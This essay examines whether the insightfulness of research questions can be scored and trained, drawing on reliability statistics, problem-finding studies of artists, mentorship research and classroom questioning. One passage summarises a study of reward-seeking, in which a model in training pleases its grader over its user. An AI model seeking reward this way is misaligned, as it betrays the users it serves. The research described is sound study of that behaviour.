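# Can the insightfulness of a research question be measured and trained for?

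## What an insightful research question is, and what measuring one requires

A research question opens an investigation without committing the investigator to a method or an answer. Some research questions occupy a field for decades, while others end in a paper that nobody uses. Psychologists use the term "problem finding" for discovering or formulating a problem, as opposed to solving a given one. Researchers who judge the resulting problems often disagree about which ones deserve the effort. This disagreement matters in practice now that developers build AI research assistants that propose questions as well as answer them. Testing such an assistant, or training a better one, requires a way to score the questions it proposes.

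The choice of question also matters more as AI gets better at answering, and mathematicians are among the first to face this. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the discipline's highest honours. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. They call problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and they point out that years of training used to teach people to formulate new questions as well as answer old ones. In a Mastodon post three days earlier, Tao (2026) wrote that AI tools have flattened the differences in difficulty that mathematicians relied on to find promising problems, so these problems are now the scarce resource.

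### Topic, gap, question and idea

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) distinguish between gaps, research questions and research ideas, which researchers often conflate. A gap is a missing piece in the literature, such as an unresolved disagreement or an untested assumption. A research question turns the gap into something to investigate. A research idea is a proposed method for answering one or more research questions. A topic comes before all of these and only names an area. They take this order partly from Booth, Colomb and Williams, whose handbook *The Craft of Research* describes a movement from topic to question to problem to argument.

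An example from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, runs through all four. It concerns reward-seeking, where a model in training may come to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) identifies a gap in the obvious test for this. Suppose researchers convince a model that its grader prefers one style of code, and the model switches to that style. It may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that the user likes the style too, and the behaviour looks the same either way. One research question this gap raises is whether a model follows its grader or its user when it believes they want different things. The paper's idea is to give the model contrasting beliefs about what each wants, by training it further on synthetic documents, and to observe how its behaviour changes.

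The same gap could also lead someone to ask how often graders and users want different things in ordinary training, and someone else could try to answer the original question by inspecting the model's internal activations. An assessor who scores the idea must weigh its method, feasibility and likely experiments, but one who scores only the question can ignore these. In practice the two are hard to score separately, because a detailed plan makes a weak question look serious. The instructions for a language-model judge in *SGHA* (2026), a system for discovering research problems, tell the judge not to reward a polished plan when the underlying problem is vague, and to check whether a text states a clear problem "rather than a broad topic or loose motivation".

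### The parts of insightfulness

A workable definition is that a question is insightful if it is not obvious beforehand, someone can pursue it, its answer would change understanding, and what it takes for granted is true. The last condition usually goes unstated. A question can meet any of these conditions without meeting the others.

Significance is easiest to see in questions that lack it. In another September 2026 post, Tao (2026) gave the example of asking for the digit of pi at position 10^(10^10). The question is precise and nobody knows the answer, but nothing else in mathematics depends on it. Anyone can generate unlimited questions of this kind. A similar question in alignment would be whether models seek reward more often when a prompt has an odd number of words.

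A tractable question is neither too easy nor too hard for the tools available at the time. Tao observes that many open problems are either too easy or too impossible, relative to known techniques, for anyone to learn from attempting them. For example, the question of what a model would do if nobody could ever observe it again is significant, but any experiment on it is itself an observation. The question becomes tractable once researchers can make a model believe that nobody is watching.

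A question is non-obvious if it would not readily occur to someone who knows the literature. Whether developers can make AI systems do what people intend is among the most significant questions, but every newcomer asks it. Whether the reward-seeking result holds for a second model is worth knowing and easy to pursue, but it occurs to anyone who finishes the paper. That question may be new, if nobody has tried a second model, but it is still obvious. Sinhahajari and colleagues similarly observe that some questions are polished and "gap-shaped" but stay too close to one source paper to open a direction of research.

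Presuppositions cause trouble because a question can hide them. "At what stage of training does a model stop serving its user and start serving its grader?" assumes that the model served its user at first and later switched. If either assumption is false, no measurement can answer the question. Some eighteenth-century chemists asked how phlogiston, the substance they thought burning metals gave off, could have negative weight, and chemists made progress by giving up the idea of phlogiston. Judges using the *SGHA* rubric check whether a formulation makes clear which assumptions it uses, relaxes or questions. They can do this from the text alone, but checking whether the assumptions are true requires evidence about the subject.

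A question needs all four parts, so averaging their scores is misleading. On a scale from 0 to 3, a question that scores 3, 3, 3 and 0 averages 2.25 and ranks above one that scores 2 on every part, although the first may be unanswerable and the second is worth a year of someone's work.

### Four ways to score a question

The easiest method is to check whether the text of a question is specific, complete and clear about its terms. *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project that trained a language model to ask reviewers' questions about papers, filtered its data with rules of this sort. They reject vague questions, generic requests to discuss limitations, and questions that make no sense without their context. Such rules are quick and repeatable, and they catch many bad questions, but Tao's question about a digit of pi would pass all three. Rules also reflect the purpose they were written for. *IntelliAsk*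 excludes speculative questions and requests for hypothetical experiments, which makes sense for comments on a finished paper but would reject a large share of research questions.

Experts in the field can judge whether a question is significant and non-obvious, which can't be determined from its text alone. They rate each question or say which of two is better. But they are slow and expensive, they disagree, and they often cannot say what their judgements are based on. This fits the view of some writers on scientific taste that choosing good problems relies largely on tacit knowledge.

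Another approach is to judge a question by what came of pursuing it, using citations, prizes, or an assessment of the finished work. This comes closest to measuring what people care about. But the outcome also depends on how well the researchers did the work, how well known they were, and luck, and it takes years to observe. This approach also can't identify good questions that nobody pursued, because they have no outcome to assess.

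Finally, one can score a question by how much information its answer would provide, measured by how far it is likely to shift what people believe. An experiment will probably teach people little if they all predict its result with 99% confidence, and more if they are evenly split. The calculation needs a list of possible answers with a probability for each, which open research questions, unlike well-defined puzzles, usually don't provide. It also treats all information as equally important unless someone adds a judgement of what matters. Each case below uses at least one of these four methods.

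### Reliability, validity and chance agreement

Any score for insightfulness has to be judged separately on reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree, and validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. For example, a question's word count is almost perfectly reliable but has almost no validity as a measure of insight.

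Psychologists usually model an observed score as a true value plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences. If the true differences among a set of questions have a variance of 4 and the raters' errors also have a variance of 4, reliability is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) point out in *The reliability paradox* that reliability also falls when the things measured are alike, which people tend to forget. If the same raters score a set of uniformly strong questions with a true variance of 1, reliability drops to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, even though the variance of their errors is still 4. A test made up only of questions from published papers may have low reliability for this reason.

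Averaging the scores of more raters increases reliability. If one rater has reliability ρ, the average of *k* comparable raters has reliability *k*ρ/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), according to the standard Spearman–Brown formula (Ellis, 2012, *A standard for test reliability in group research*). If one rater has reliability 0.3, the average of three reaches 0.56 and the average of ten reaches 0.81. Averaging works because errors cancel out, so it doesn't reduce an error that all the raters share. High reliability also doesn't prove that a test measures one thing. Ellis describes a test in which half the items measure one trait and half measure an unrelated one. Coefficient alpha, a common estimate of reliability, is 0.35 when the test has four items and 0.80 when it has twenty. A long rubric that mixes clarity with significance could look reliable in the same way.

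Raw agreement can also make judges look more consistent than they are. Sinhahajari and colleagues showed two experts 50 pairs of questions, each with one question reconstructed from a published paper and one written by a model, and asked which was less obvious. The experts gave the same verdict on 60% of the pairs. But the first expert chose the published question 78% of the time, the model's 14%, and called the rest ties, while the second expert's shares were 56%, 38% and 6%. Random verdicts in those proportions would agree on 0.78 × 0.56 + 0.14 × 0.38 + 0.08 × 0.06 of the pairs, or about 49.5%. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.600 − 0.495)/(1 − 0.495), or about 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Lopsided verdicts also distort pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which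 a judge picks the item that the reference label prefers. Random guessing gives 50%, but a judge that always picked the published question would match the first expert 78% of the time without reading either question.

Unreliable measures make real relationships look weak. Ellis states the rule, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

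Suppose the true correlation between the quality of questions and the value of the work that follows is 0.60, expert ratings of the questions have a reliability of 0.40, and the measure of the finished work has a reliability of 0.50. A study using these measures will find, on average, a correlation of 0.60 × √(0.40 × 0.50) = 0.27. A reader could easily conclude that experts have little idea which questions are good. Even if the true correlation were 1, the study would find only 0.45 on average.

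Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation, but the estimate is imprecise when reliabilities are low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

The reliability a measure needs depends on its use. Ellis calculates that a study with conventional error rates needs 42 subjects to detect a large difference between two groups if the measure is perfectly reliable, and 388 if its reliability is only 0.10. By the same reasoning, noisy ratings of enough questions can show that one AI assistant asks better questions than another on average, but they cannot pick out the best question on the list. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.3, then under the usual assumptions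 a question that scores 2 points above average has a true score only about 0.6 points above average.

### Training a model, and what can go wrong with the score

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. They can then adapt it through supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation in which they show it examples, such as summaries of a field each followed by a good question, and adjust its internal weights to make it more likely to produce the example text. This requires only good examples, but the model may pick up their style without the thinking behind them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, something scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A program can score a formal proof by checking each step. When no automatic check can judge the quality of the work, developers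 often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict a quality score, typically from pairs in which a person has marked the better item. Reinforcement learning can take the model beyond the examples, toward whatever kind of output scores highly.

A language-model judge is a language model used to score work, usually by grading one item or comparing several against a written rubric. It costs little and doesn't tire, but its verdict can depend heavily on how it is prompted. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. The model correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this plain. Building a fixed answer from the model's judgement and separate checks of the cited papers raised that 8% to 95%.

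A score is harder to rely on in training than in testing. Goodhart's law holds that a proxy, or measurable stand-in for a quality, tends to stop tracking that quality once it becomes the target. Suppose people wrote 200 questions, 100 of which name a specific gap in the literature. If 70 of those are good, and only 30 of the other 100 are, then naming a gap is a useful sign of a good question. A developer who rewards a model for naming gaps will soon have 100 questions out of 100 that name one, but perhaps still only 30 good ones, because naming a gap never made a question good. The two went together in the original set because careful people tended to do both.

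Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, describes problem solving as a proxy for the longer-term goals of mathematics that was largely accurate while proofs were scarce, but has become misaligned now that AI produces them in abundance. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, asks which proxies should replace it, and proposes giving "motivated explanations" as much academic credit as proofs of open problems have had. Computers can check a proof, but other mathematicians still have to judge whether an explanation is compelling.

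## Studies of artists and scientists who choose problems well

Psychologists began studying problem finding experimentally in the 1960s, starting with artists. Jacob Getzels of the University of Chicago had argued, mostly from anecdotes about creative scientists, that these people stand out less for solving problems than for noticing and formulating new ones. His student Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi wanted to test this by watching people at work. He chose drawing because an observer can follow it from blank sheet to finished piece, whereas a scientist's choice of problem is largely hidden. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi's 1976 book *The Creative Vision* made the study famous. *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014) reprints the 1971 paper that reported its main results.

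### The still-life experiment

The participants were 31 men in their third or fourth year at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. Each came alone to a studio where 27 objects lay on a table, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book, a velvet hat and a polished gear shift. He arranged the ones he liked on a second table and drew until he considered the drawing finished, while an observer took notes and photographs. Nobody told him what the drawing should be about. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels call this a discovered problem, because the person has to work out what the problem is, how to approach it and what would count as a solution. In a presented problem, such as a textbook exercise, someone else has settled all three.

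The researchers scored three behaviours before each student began to draw and three while he drew. Five well-known artists and critics then rated each drawing from 1 to 9 for originality, overall aesthetic value and craftsmanship, without knowing who had drawn it. The table shows how each behaviour correlated with the combined ratings. Each student's total is the number of behaviours on which he scored above the median.

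| What the researchers scored | Originality | Overall value | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before drawing** | | | |
| How many objects he handled | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| How rarely the other students chose the objects he used | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| How closely he explored them, for example by feeling their weight or looking through the lens | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Total | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
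| **While drawing** | | | |
| How late the drawing took on its final structure | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Whether he switched materials or rearranged the objects | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| How far the drawing departed from the arrangement | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Students who explored more before drawing produced work that the critics found more original. Exploration was about half as strongly linked to craftsmanship, so it was probably not just a sign of general skill. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.67 between exploration and originality after holding overall value and craftsmanship constant, but that number is doubtful. The critics' ratings of originality and overall value correlated at 0.90, so little variation in originality remains once overall value is held constant. The standard formula for partial correlation, applied to the paper's other correlations,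 also gives a lower figure of about 0.46.

The five critics agreed poorly with one another, and one equated originality with "honesty" and "naivete". A single critic's originality ratings had a reliability of 0.31, and averaging all five critics' ratings raised this to 0.69, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Correcting the correlation of 0.54 for the noise in the ratings gives 0.54/√0.69, or about 0.65. But the sample had only 31 students, so the 95% confidence interval around the uncorrected correlation is wide, from about 0.23 to 0.75.

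Later accounts tend to stress how late a drawing took on its final structure, the one measure that had almost no relationship with originality in the 1971 data. In his 2014 introduction, Csikszentmihalyi illustrates the study with the photographs and recalls that critics preferred drawings that changed along the way to those that were recognisable from the first strokes. The psychologist Keith Sawyer, another of his former students, describes in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* how students experimented for up to 50 minutes of an allotted hour and then rushed to finish. According to the 1971 paper, however, there was no time limit. In the data, the students who did better had examined the objects closely and then drawn something other than what was in front of them.

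The study also didn't rate the problems themselves, such as whether one arrangement of objects was a more promising start than another. The critics rated finished drawings, and the observers recorded how students looked for something to draw. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels warn against concluding that touching many objects causes originality. By Goodhart's law, touching many objects would stop being a useful sign of originality once teachers graded students on it.

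### What became of the students

About five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the 31 students and asked about gallery shows, dealers, sales and museum collections. According to Sawyer, those who had explored more in the experiment were far more successful, and eight of the 11 students with the lowest problem-finding scores had left art. The education website edCircuit dates this follow-up to seven years after the experiment. It also reports a second follow-up, 11 years after the first, in which the problem finders were again the most successful.

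This is an unusually long follow-up of a measure taken in a single sitting, but the evidence is thin. If two of those eight men had kept painting, the striking figure would have been six out of 11. The four men the researchers couldn't trace matter in a sample this small, especially if people who leave art are harder to find. Motivation could also explain the result, since a student who cares more about art may both spend longer with the objects and put up with more years of poverty.

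Career success is a questionable measure of how well someone finds problems. Eighteen years on, Csikszentmihalyi found some of the most gifted fine artists from the wider study selling real estate or remodelling houses, and one was a successful plumbing contractor. Women at the school had outscored men on the creativity tests, and their teachers had rated them as more promising. Yet none of the women was exhibiting or professionally known by then, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. It seems unlikely that the women had all been worse at finding problems. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that creative success depends heavily on what he calls the field, the critics, dealers and curators who decide what to admit. Journal editors and prize committees play the same part in science, so citations and prizes are questionable measures of a good research question for the same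 reason.

### Problem finding across 40 studies

*A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding* (Abdulla, 2016) combined 196 correlations from 40 studies with 6,649 participants. *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018) is a journal version based on the same number of studies and participants. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.32). If that is right, the better problem finder of two people would also be the more creative one about 57% of the time.

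The correlations behind the average vary widely, from −0.50 to 0.99, and sampling error accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The 0.99 comes from a study of 2,636 people and is hardly credible, given how noisy psychological tests are. Dropping it lowers the average to 0.20. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats all 196 correlations as separate evidence although 40 of them come from a single study. A check for publication bias was also positive, as it would be if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, though Abdulla notes that other causes can produce the same pattern.

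Attempts to repeat the Chicago study have been inconclusive. Bouchard and Drauden used a similar method in 1976 and found correlations of −0.45, −0.17, 0.15 and 0.65 on different measures. Moore found a correlation of 0.59 among middle-school writers in 1985, but the interval ran from 0.13 to 0.84. Many of the other studies compare one short test with another. A typical creativity test asks participants to list as many square things as they can, and someone who gives many answers will probably also produce many problems on the other test. In studies that assessed creativity through an actual product, the average correlation was 0.25.

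The average correlation in this literature is lower for science and mathematics (0.16) than for art (0.20) or writing (0.36). In one study that included working scientists, Rostan (1994) gave problem-finding and problem-solving tasks to 80 male artists and scientists, some critically acclaimed and others only competent. In both professions, the acclaimed men divided their time on the tasks differently from the competent ones. But the correlations Abdulla lists for this study range from −0.11 to 0.65, and the acclaimed men may have acquired their habits during their careers.

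### Tacit knowledge and apprenticeship

Some researchers deny that problem finding is a separate ability. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics, argued that scientific creativity is ordinary problem solving. He helped write BACON, a program that rediscovered known scientific laws from data. Csikszentmihalyi replied in 1988 that the programmers gave BACON data they already knew contained a regularity, so they had done the problem finding themselves. He also noted that graduate students arrive with 17 years of training in solving problems, yet few can find an important new one for a thesis. His reply shows that BACON didn't find its own problems, but it doesn't show that finding them takes a different kind of thinking.

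Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, concluded in his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension* that seeing a good problem means sensing that scattered clues hang together before one can say how. He called such knowledge tacit because people rely on it without being able to put it into words, much as they recognise a face. He used the idea to explain how some scientists choose problems well despite a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*: if you know what you are looking for, there is nothing to discover, and if you don't know, you can't expect to find it. As an example, he gave the followers of Copernicus, who were convinced that the sun-centred system was true long before Newton could explain it.

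Polanyi's example of the Copernicans is persuasive partly because they were right. The chemists who built their research on phlogiston presumably had the same feeling of hidden order. A sense of promise counts as knowledge only if it is right more often than chance, and Polanyi doesn't count how often it was wrong.

Polanyi argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that a skill can't be taught as rules if nobody can state them, which would apply to choosing problems. He thought an apprentice learns a craft like research by watching and imitating a master, and so picks up rules that even the master couldn't state. Classroom training in questioning assumes instead that written instructions can convey at least part of the skill. If Polanyi is right, any written rubric for an AI model would leave something out, but the model might still learn the missing part from enough good examples.

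In her 1977 book *Scientific Elite*, the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found that 48 of the 92 Nobel laureates who had done their prizewinning research in the United States by 1972 had worked under an older laureate as students, postdoctoral researchers or junior collaborators. Those she interviewed said they valued seeing how their masters worked and thought, and what their masters regarded as important. They said they had learned few facts this way.

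But able students seek out the best laboratories, and the best laboratories choose among them. Suppose that mentors teach nothing, and that 20 students out of 1,000 will make a major discovery wherever they train. If famous laboratories select 100 of the students, including 10 of those 20, half of the discoverers will have had a famous mentor. The famous laboratories will have a success rate of 10%, against about 1% elsewhere. Zuckerman recognised that selection worked in both directions, but her interviews can't separate its effect from that of teaching.

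In 2020, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi studied mentorship using records of nearly 40,000 scientists, who had published more than a million papers between 1960 and 2017. They compared scientists who had trained with a future prizewinner before the prize, when its prestige could not yet attract better students, with scientists whose mentors had similar records and reputations at the time but never won. The protégés of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their field. They did best when they worked on their own topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. This fits the idea that mentors pass on a way of choosing problems, since students who had merely inherited a good topic should have done best by staying with it. But the same pattern would appear if the strongest students were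 simply the most independent. Matching on published records also can't rule out that perceptive students noticed something about a future prizewinner that the records missed, or that prizewinners later helped their former students win.

The Nazi government's dismissal of professors created something closer to an experiment. In a 2010 paper, the economist Fabian Waldinger studied doctoral students in mathematics at German universities, some of which lost many of their best professors. The students hadn't expected the dismissals when they chose their universities, so selection can't explain the results. Waldinger estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10. Good professors evidently help their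 students' careers, but none of these studies measured how well anyone chose problems, so it's still unclear whether professors improve their students' choice of problems, their technique or their connections.

### Learning taste from feedback

AI alignment researchers usually speak of "research taste". *Research Taste*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, where many of them write, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Neel Nanda, who has mentored many newcomers to interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), uses the term more broadly, for every open-ended decision in a project, such as which odd result to follow up, which experiment would separate two explanations and what a paper's main claim should be. He thinks that talent helps but that people mostly learn taste, partly as explicit knowledge of the field and partly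 as gut feeling.

Nanda compares this learning to training a neural network, which improves with more and better data. A researcher may find out within hours or days whether an experiment was a good one, but may wait months or years to find out whether a research problem was, and so sees few such results in a career. Nanda therefore expects judgement about experiments to develop much faster than judgement about problems, and advises beginners to rely on a mentor when choosing problems.

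Slow feedback makes it hard to learn how to choose projects well. Suppose a researcher is comparing two rules of thumb for choosing projects, and that projects succeed 60% of the time under one rule and 40% under the other. At two projects a year, trying each rule five times takes five years. By then, the better rule will have produced more successes only about 63% of the time. The two will be tied 20% of the time, and the worse rule will look better the remaining 17%. With 50 quick experiments for each rule, which might take less than a year, the better rule would come out ahead about 97% of the time.

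Nanda argues that mentors help because they can give students feedback now on a choice whose results would take a year to arrive. He suggests that students predict what their mentor will say about a choice before asking, and then find out why they were wrong. This makes Polanyi's apprenticeship more deliberate, but it assumes that mentors can explain a fair amount of their reasoning when pressed. Students also learn to predict the mentor's judgement, which itself rests on the same slow feedback. Another way to avoid the wait is to learn from thousands of finished projects at once, as AI systems trained to predict citations do.

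Nanda warns that researchers tend to feel sure of their judgement long before it is reliable, and he recommends writing predictions down and checking them later. He also finds that research taste often transfers poorly from other fields. He draws on experience, not a controlled study, but he makes a testable claim that researchers' forecasts about single experiments should improve faster with practice than their forecasts about whole projects.

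### How much taste varies

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, needs to quantify research taste because its model of AI progress depends on how much better AI systems could become at choosing research ideas. The project assumes that the best human researchers, about three standard deviations above the median, have 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and that each standard deviation multiplies taste by roughly the same factor, about 1.55. At that rate, an AI system nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste. The project considers the constant factor a reasonable approximation only around the human range, and its model includes limits that keep growth below this rate.

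A survey with 12 responses provides some support for that assumption. The project used the answers to compare how steeply taste rises between the 90th percentile and the top with how steeply it rises between the median and the top. A ratio of 1 would mean the factor is the same throughout. The median ratio was 1.01 if respondents were picturing a population of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they were picturing 100.

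The project itself advises great caution about these results. With 12 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest, so two medians close to 1 are weak evidence of how closely the respondents agreed. More importantly, the survey collected impressions of how much researchers differ, and those impressions presumably come from watching careers. A researcher with good taste, plenty of computing power and some luck looks much like one with extraordinary taste. The survey can inform a guess about what people in the field believe, but the factor of 3.7 is a forecasting input that nobody has checked against a record of which researchers' choices turned out well.

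## Teaching students and professionals to ask better questions

Education researchers have tested whether instruction makes people ask better questions. Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge gives some reason to doubt that it does. Most of their experiments took place in classrooms, where the teacher or the textbook usually has the answer. *Question Asking During Tutoring* (Graesser and Person, 1994) lists nine conditions for a genuine request for information, including that the asker believes the other person knows the answer. A research question doesn't meet that condition because nobody knows the answer yet.

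### Levels, categories and origins

The best-known way to grade questions comes from a taxonomy of educational objectives that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom edited in 1956. Its six levels are knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Teachers apply it to questions by asking what kind of thinking an answer requires. "When did the experiment take place?" requires only knowledge, while "Do the results justify the conclusion?" requires evaluation. The literacy website Reading Rockets recommends teaching the levels to pupils so they learn to write questions that go beyond facts they can look up.

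Graesser and Person sort questions into 18 categories based on the information the asker wants. The categories include verification (is it true?), quantification (how many?) and definition (what does the term mean?). They call six of them deep-reasoning questions. These are about what caused something, what would follow from it, what someone's goal was, how someone did something, what made an action possible, or why an expected event didn't happen. A question's wording doesn't determine its category. For example, "Did the drug dosage decrease the anxiety?" can be answered yes or no, but it counts as a question about causes.

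The two researchers also graded questions on a five-point scale based on Bloom's taxonomy. Questions about specific facts and terms score 1, questions about conventions and methods score 2, and questions about principles and theories score 3. Questions that require interpretation or extrapolation score 4, and those that require application, analysis, synthesis or evaluation score 5. The table applies both schemes to six questions that someone might ask after reading about the Chicago still-life experiment.

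| Question | Category | Deep-reasoning? | Bloom-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many objects lay on the table? | Quantification | No | 1 |
| Why did Csikszentmihalyi study drawing and not science? | Goal | Yes | 1 |
| How did the observers record what each student did? | Procedure | Yes | 1 |
| What would happen if a teacher told students to handle more objects? | Consequence | Yes | 4 |
| How does a critic's judgement of a drawing differ from an editor's judgement of a paper? | Comparison | No | 5 |
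| How convincing is a correlation found in 31 students? | Judgement | No | 5 |

The schemes agree on the first and fourth questions and disagree on the other four. The questions about Csikszentmihalyi's choice and the observers' records ask for reasons and procedures, but a reader can answer both from memory. The last two require analysis and evaluation, but the six deep-reasoning categories don't include comparisons or judgements. Another grader might give the comparison a 4, but the schemes would still disagree on it.

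Graesser and Person found a correlation of 0.64 between the share of a student's questions that were deep-reasoning and the share that were deep on the Bloom-based scale. They took this as evidence that deep-reasoning questions really are deep. But they counted every score of 2 or more as deep, and although 30% of the students' questions reached 2, only 7% reached 4 or 5. The deep-reasoning category also includes questions about how to do something, such as how to add two fractions. These made up more than half of the college students' deep-reasoning questions and about three quarters of those from seventh graders learning algebra.

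Both schemes are reliable. Two judges reached a reliability of at least 0.96 when assigning categories and 0.85 on the Bloom-based scale, compared with 0.69 for the five art critics' combined originality ratings. Judges probably agree more easily on what a question asks for than on how good it is. Neither scheme measures whether a question is obvious, whether its answer would matter, or whether its presuppositions are true.

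In 1992, Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter drew a different distinction, based on what prompts a question. Pupils ask text-based questions in response to something they have read, often because a teacher told them to. They ask knowledge-based questions because they want to make sense of something. The researchers found that elementary-school children wrote higher-order questions before studying a topic than after reading about it. Children mostly asked for basic information about an unfamiliar topic, and asked about things that puzzled them when they knew more.

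Graesser and Person found something similar in tutoring, where 29% of students' questions were attempts to fill a gap in their own knowledge. Contradictions and facts that the student couldn't explain prompted 79% of these, while obvious gaps, such as an unfamiliar term, prompted 17%. Research questions often start from an anomaly too. But a grader can't tell what prompted a question from its wording alone, since one pupil may ask why the sky is blue out of curiosity and another to complete a worksheet.

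### Number, quality and achievement

Graesser and Person recorded tutoring sessions with 27 undergraduates in a research methods course and 13 seventh graders who were struggling with algebra. Earlier classroom studies had found that a whole class asks about three questions an hour, or 0.11 per student. A student with a tutor asked 26.5 an hour, about 240 times as many. Much of that difference arises because about 27 students share one teacher in a classroom. The total number of student questions per hour was about nine times as high in tutoring as in a classroom.

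Students also risk embarrassment and interrupt the lesson when they ask a question in front of a class. When Graesser and other colleagues gave students software in which asking questions was the only way to learn, the rate reached about 135 questions an hour. The number of questions someone asks evidently depends heavily on the setting, so it is a poor measure of curiosity or skill.

The undergraduates also took exams with 150 multiple-choice items. Each student had one tutoring session in each half of the course. The table shows how the questions students asked correlated with their exam scores.

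| Measure | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | −0.56 | −0.12 |
| Share that were deep-reasoning | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Share that scored 2 or more on the Bloom-based scale | −0.14 | 0.46 |
| Share that addressed a gap in the student's knowledge | −0.01 | 0.35 |

Weaker students asked more questions at first, presumably because they had more to ask about. By the second half, stronger students asked a larger share of deep questions. Graesser and Person suggest that good students learn to ask better questions once they have some experience with tutoring, but they note that the topics also changed between the halves. For deep-reasoning questions, the change from 0.36 to 0.47 is far too small to be evidence of a real change in a sample this size. Recording problems spoiled 10 of the 54 sessions, but even if all 27 second sessions had been usable, the 95% confidence interval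 around 0.47 would run from about 0.11 to 0.72.

The correlation also can't show that asking deeper questions improves exam results, because a student who already understands factorial designs is better able to ask what would happen if an experimenter added a variable. The link between questions and understanding is fairly weak, too. *Inferring what the student knows in one-to-one tutoring* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 1994) found that the quality of students' questions was only a marginal indicator of how well they understood the material, while the quality of their answers was the most reliable one.

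### Teaching pupils to question what they read

Intervention studies come closer to showing cause and effect, because researchers teach one group to ask questions and compare it with another. *Teaching Students to Generate Questions* (Rosenshine, Meister and Chapman, 1996) reviews studies that did this to improve reading comprehension. In a typical programme, the teacher gave pupils a list of signal words (who, what, when, where, why and how) and showed them how to use each one to form a question about a passage. The pupils practised with help, then alone. In one study, the psychologist Annemarie Palincsar started pupils on single sentences, then moved them on to paragraphs and whole passages.

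Other programmes gave pupils sentence stems to complete, or asked them to write questions about the parts of a story, such as the main character's goal and what stands in the way. Signal words, generic stems and story parts were the most successful prompts in the review. All three are concrete enough for a pupil to use straight away, whereas telling a pupil to find the main idea and ask about it doesn't help with the hard part.

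The benefit was larger on tests that the researchers wrote themselves, where the median effect was 0.86 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to the 81st percentile of the untrained group. On standardised tests, the median effect was 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move the same pupil to the 64th percentile. Both kinds of test used passages that the pupils hadn't seen before.

This gap probably arose because the researchers' tests resembled the training exercises, while standardised tests depend more on vocabulary and general knowledge, which a few weeks of practice would hardly change. Measurement noise also shrinks effects, but it can't explain the gap alone. Even if the researchers' tests were perfectly reliable, the standardised tests would need a reliability as low as (0.36/0.86)², or about 0.18, and published reading tests are far more reliable than that. A developer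 who trains a model to ask questions and then writes the test for it could similarly exaggerate the improvement if the test resembles the training.

Asking questions also seems to have helped about as much by itself as it did alongside other techniques. In reciprocal teaching, pupils and teacher take turns leading a discussion in which they question, summarise, predict and clarify. *Reciprocal Teaching* (Rosenshine, 2003) reports that this method had average effects of 0.88 on researchers' tests and 0.32 on standardised tests. When teachers taught only question asking, the averages were 0.89 and 0.34. These figures come from different studies with different pupils, so they don't prove that the other three techniques add nothing, but they make it less likely that the gains credited to question asking came from those techniques.

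### King's question stems

The educational psychologist Alison King gave students question stems that fit almost any subject. Rosenshine lists eight of them in *Converging Findings on Classroom Instruction*, including "How are _____ and _____ alike?", "What do you think causes _____?" and "What are the strengths and weaknesses of _____?" Students filled in the blanks with ideas from a lesson or a passage and asked each other the questions in small groups. Those who practised this way understood new material better than students in a control group. King also found that students who questioned each other with such stems gave better explanations.

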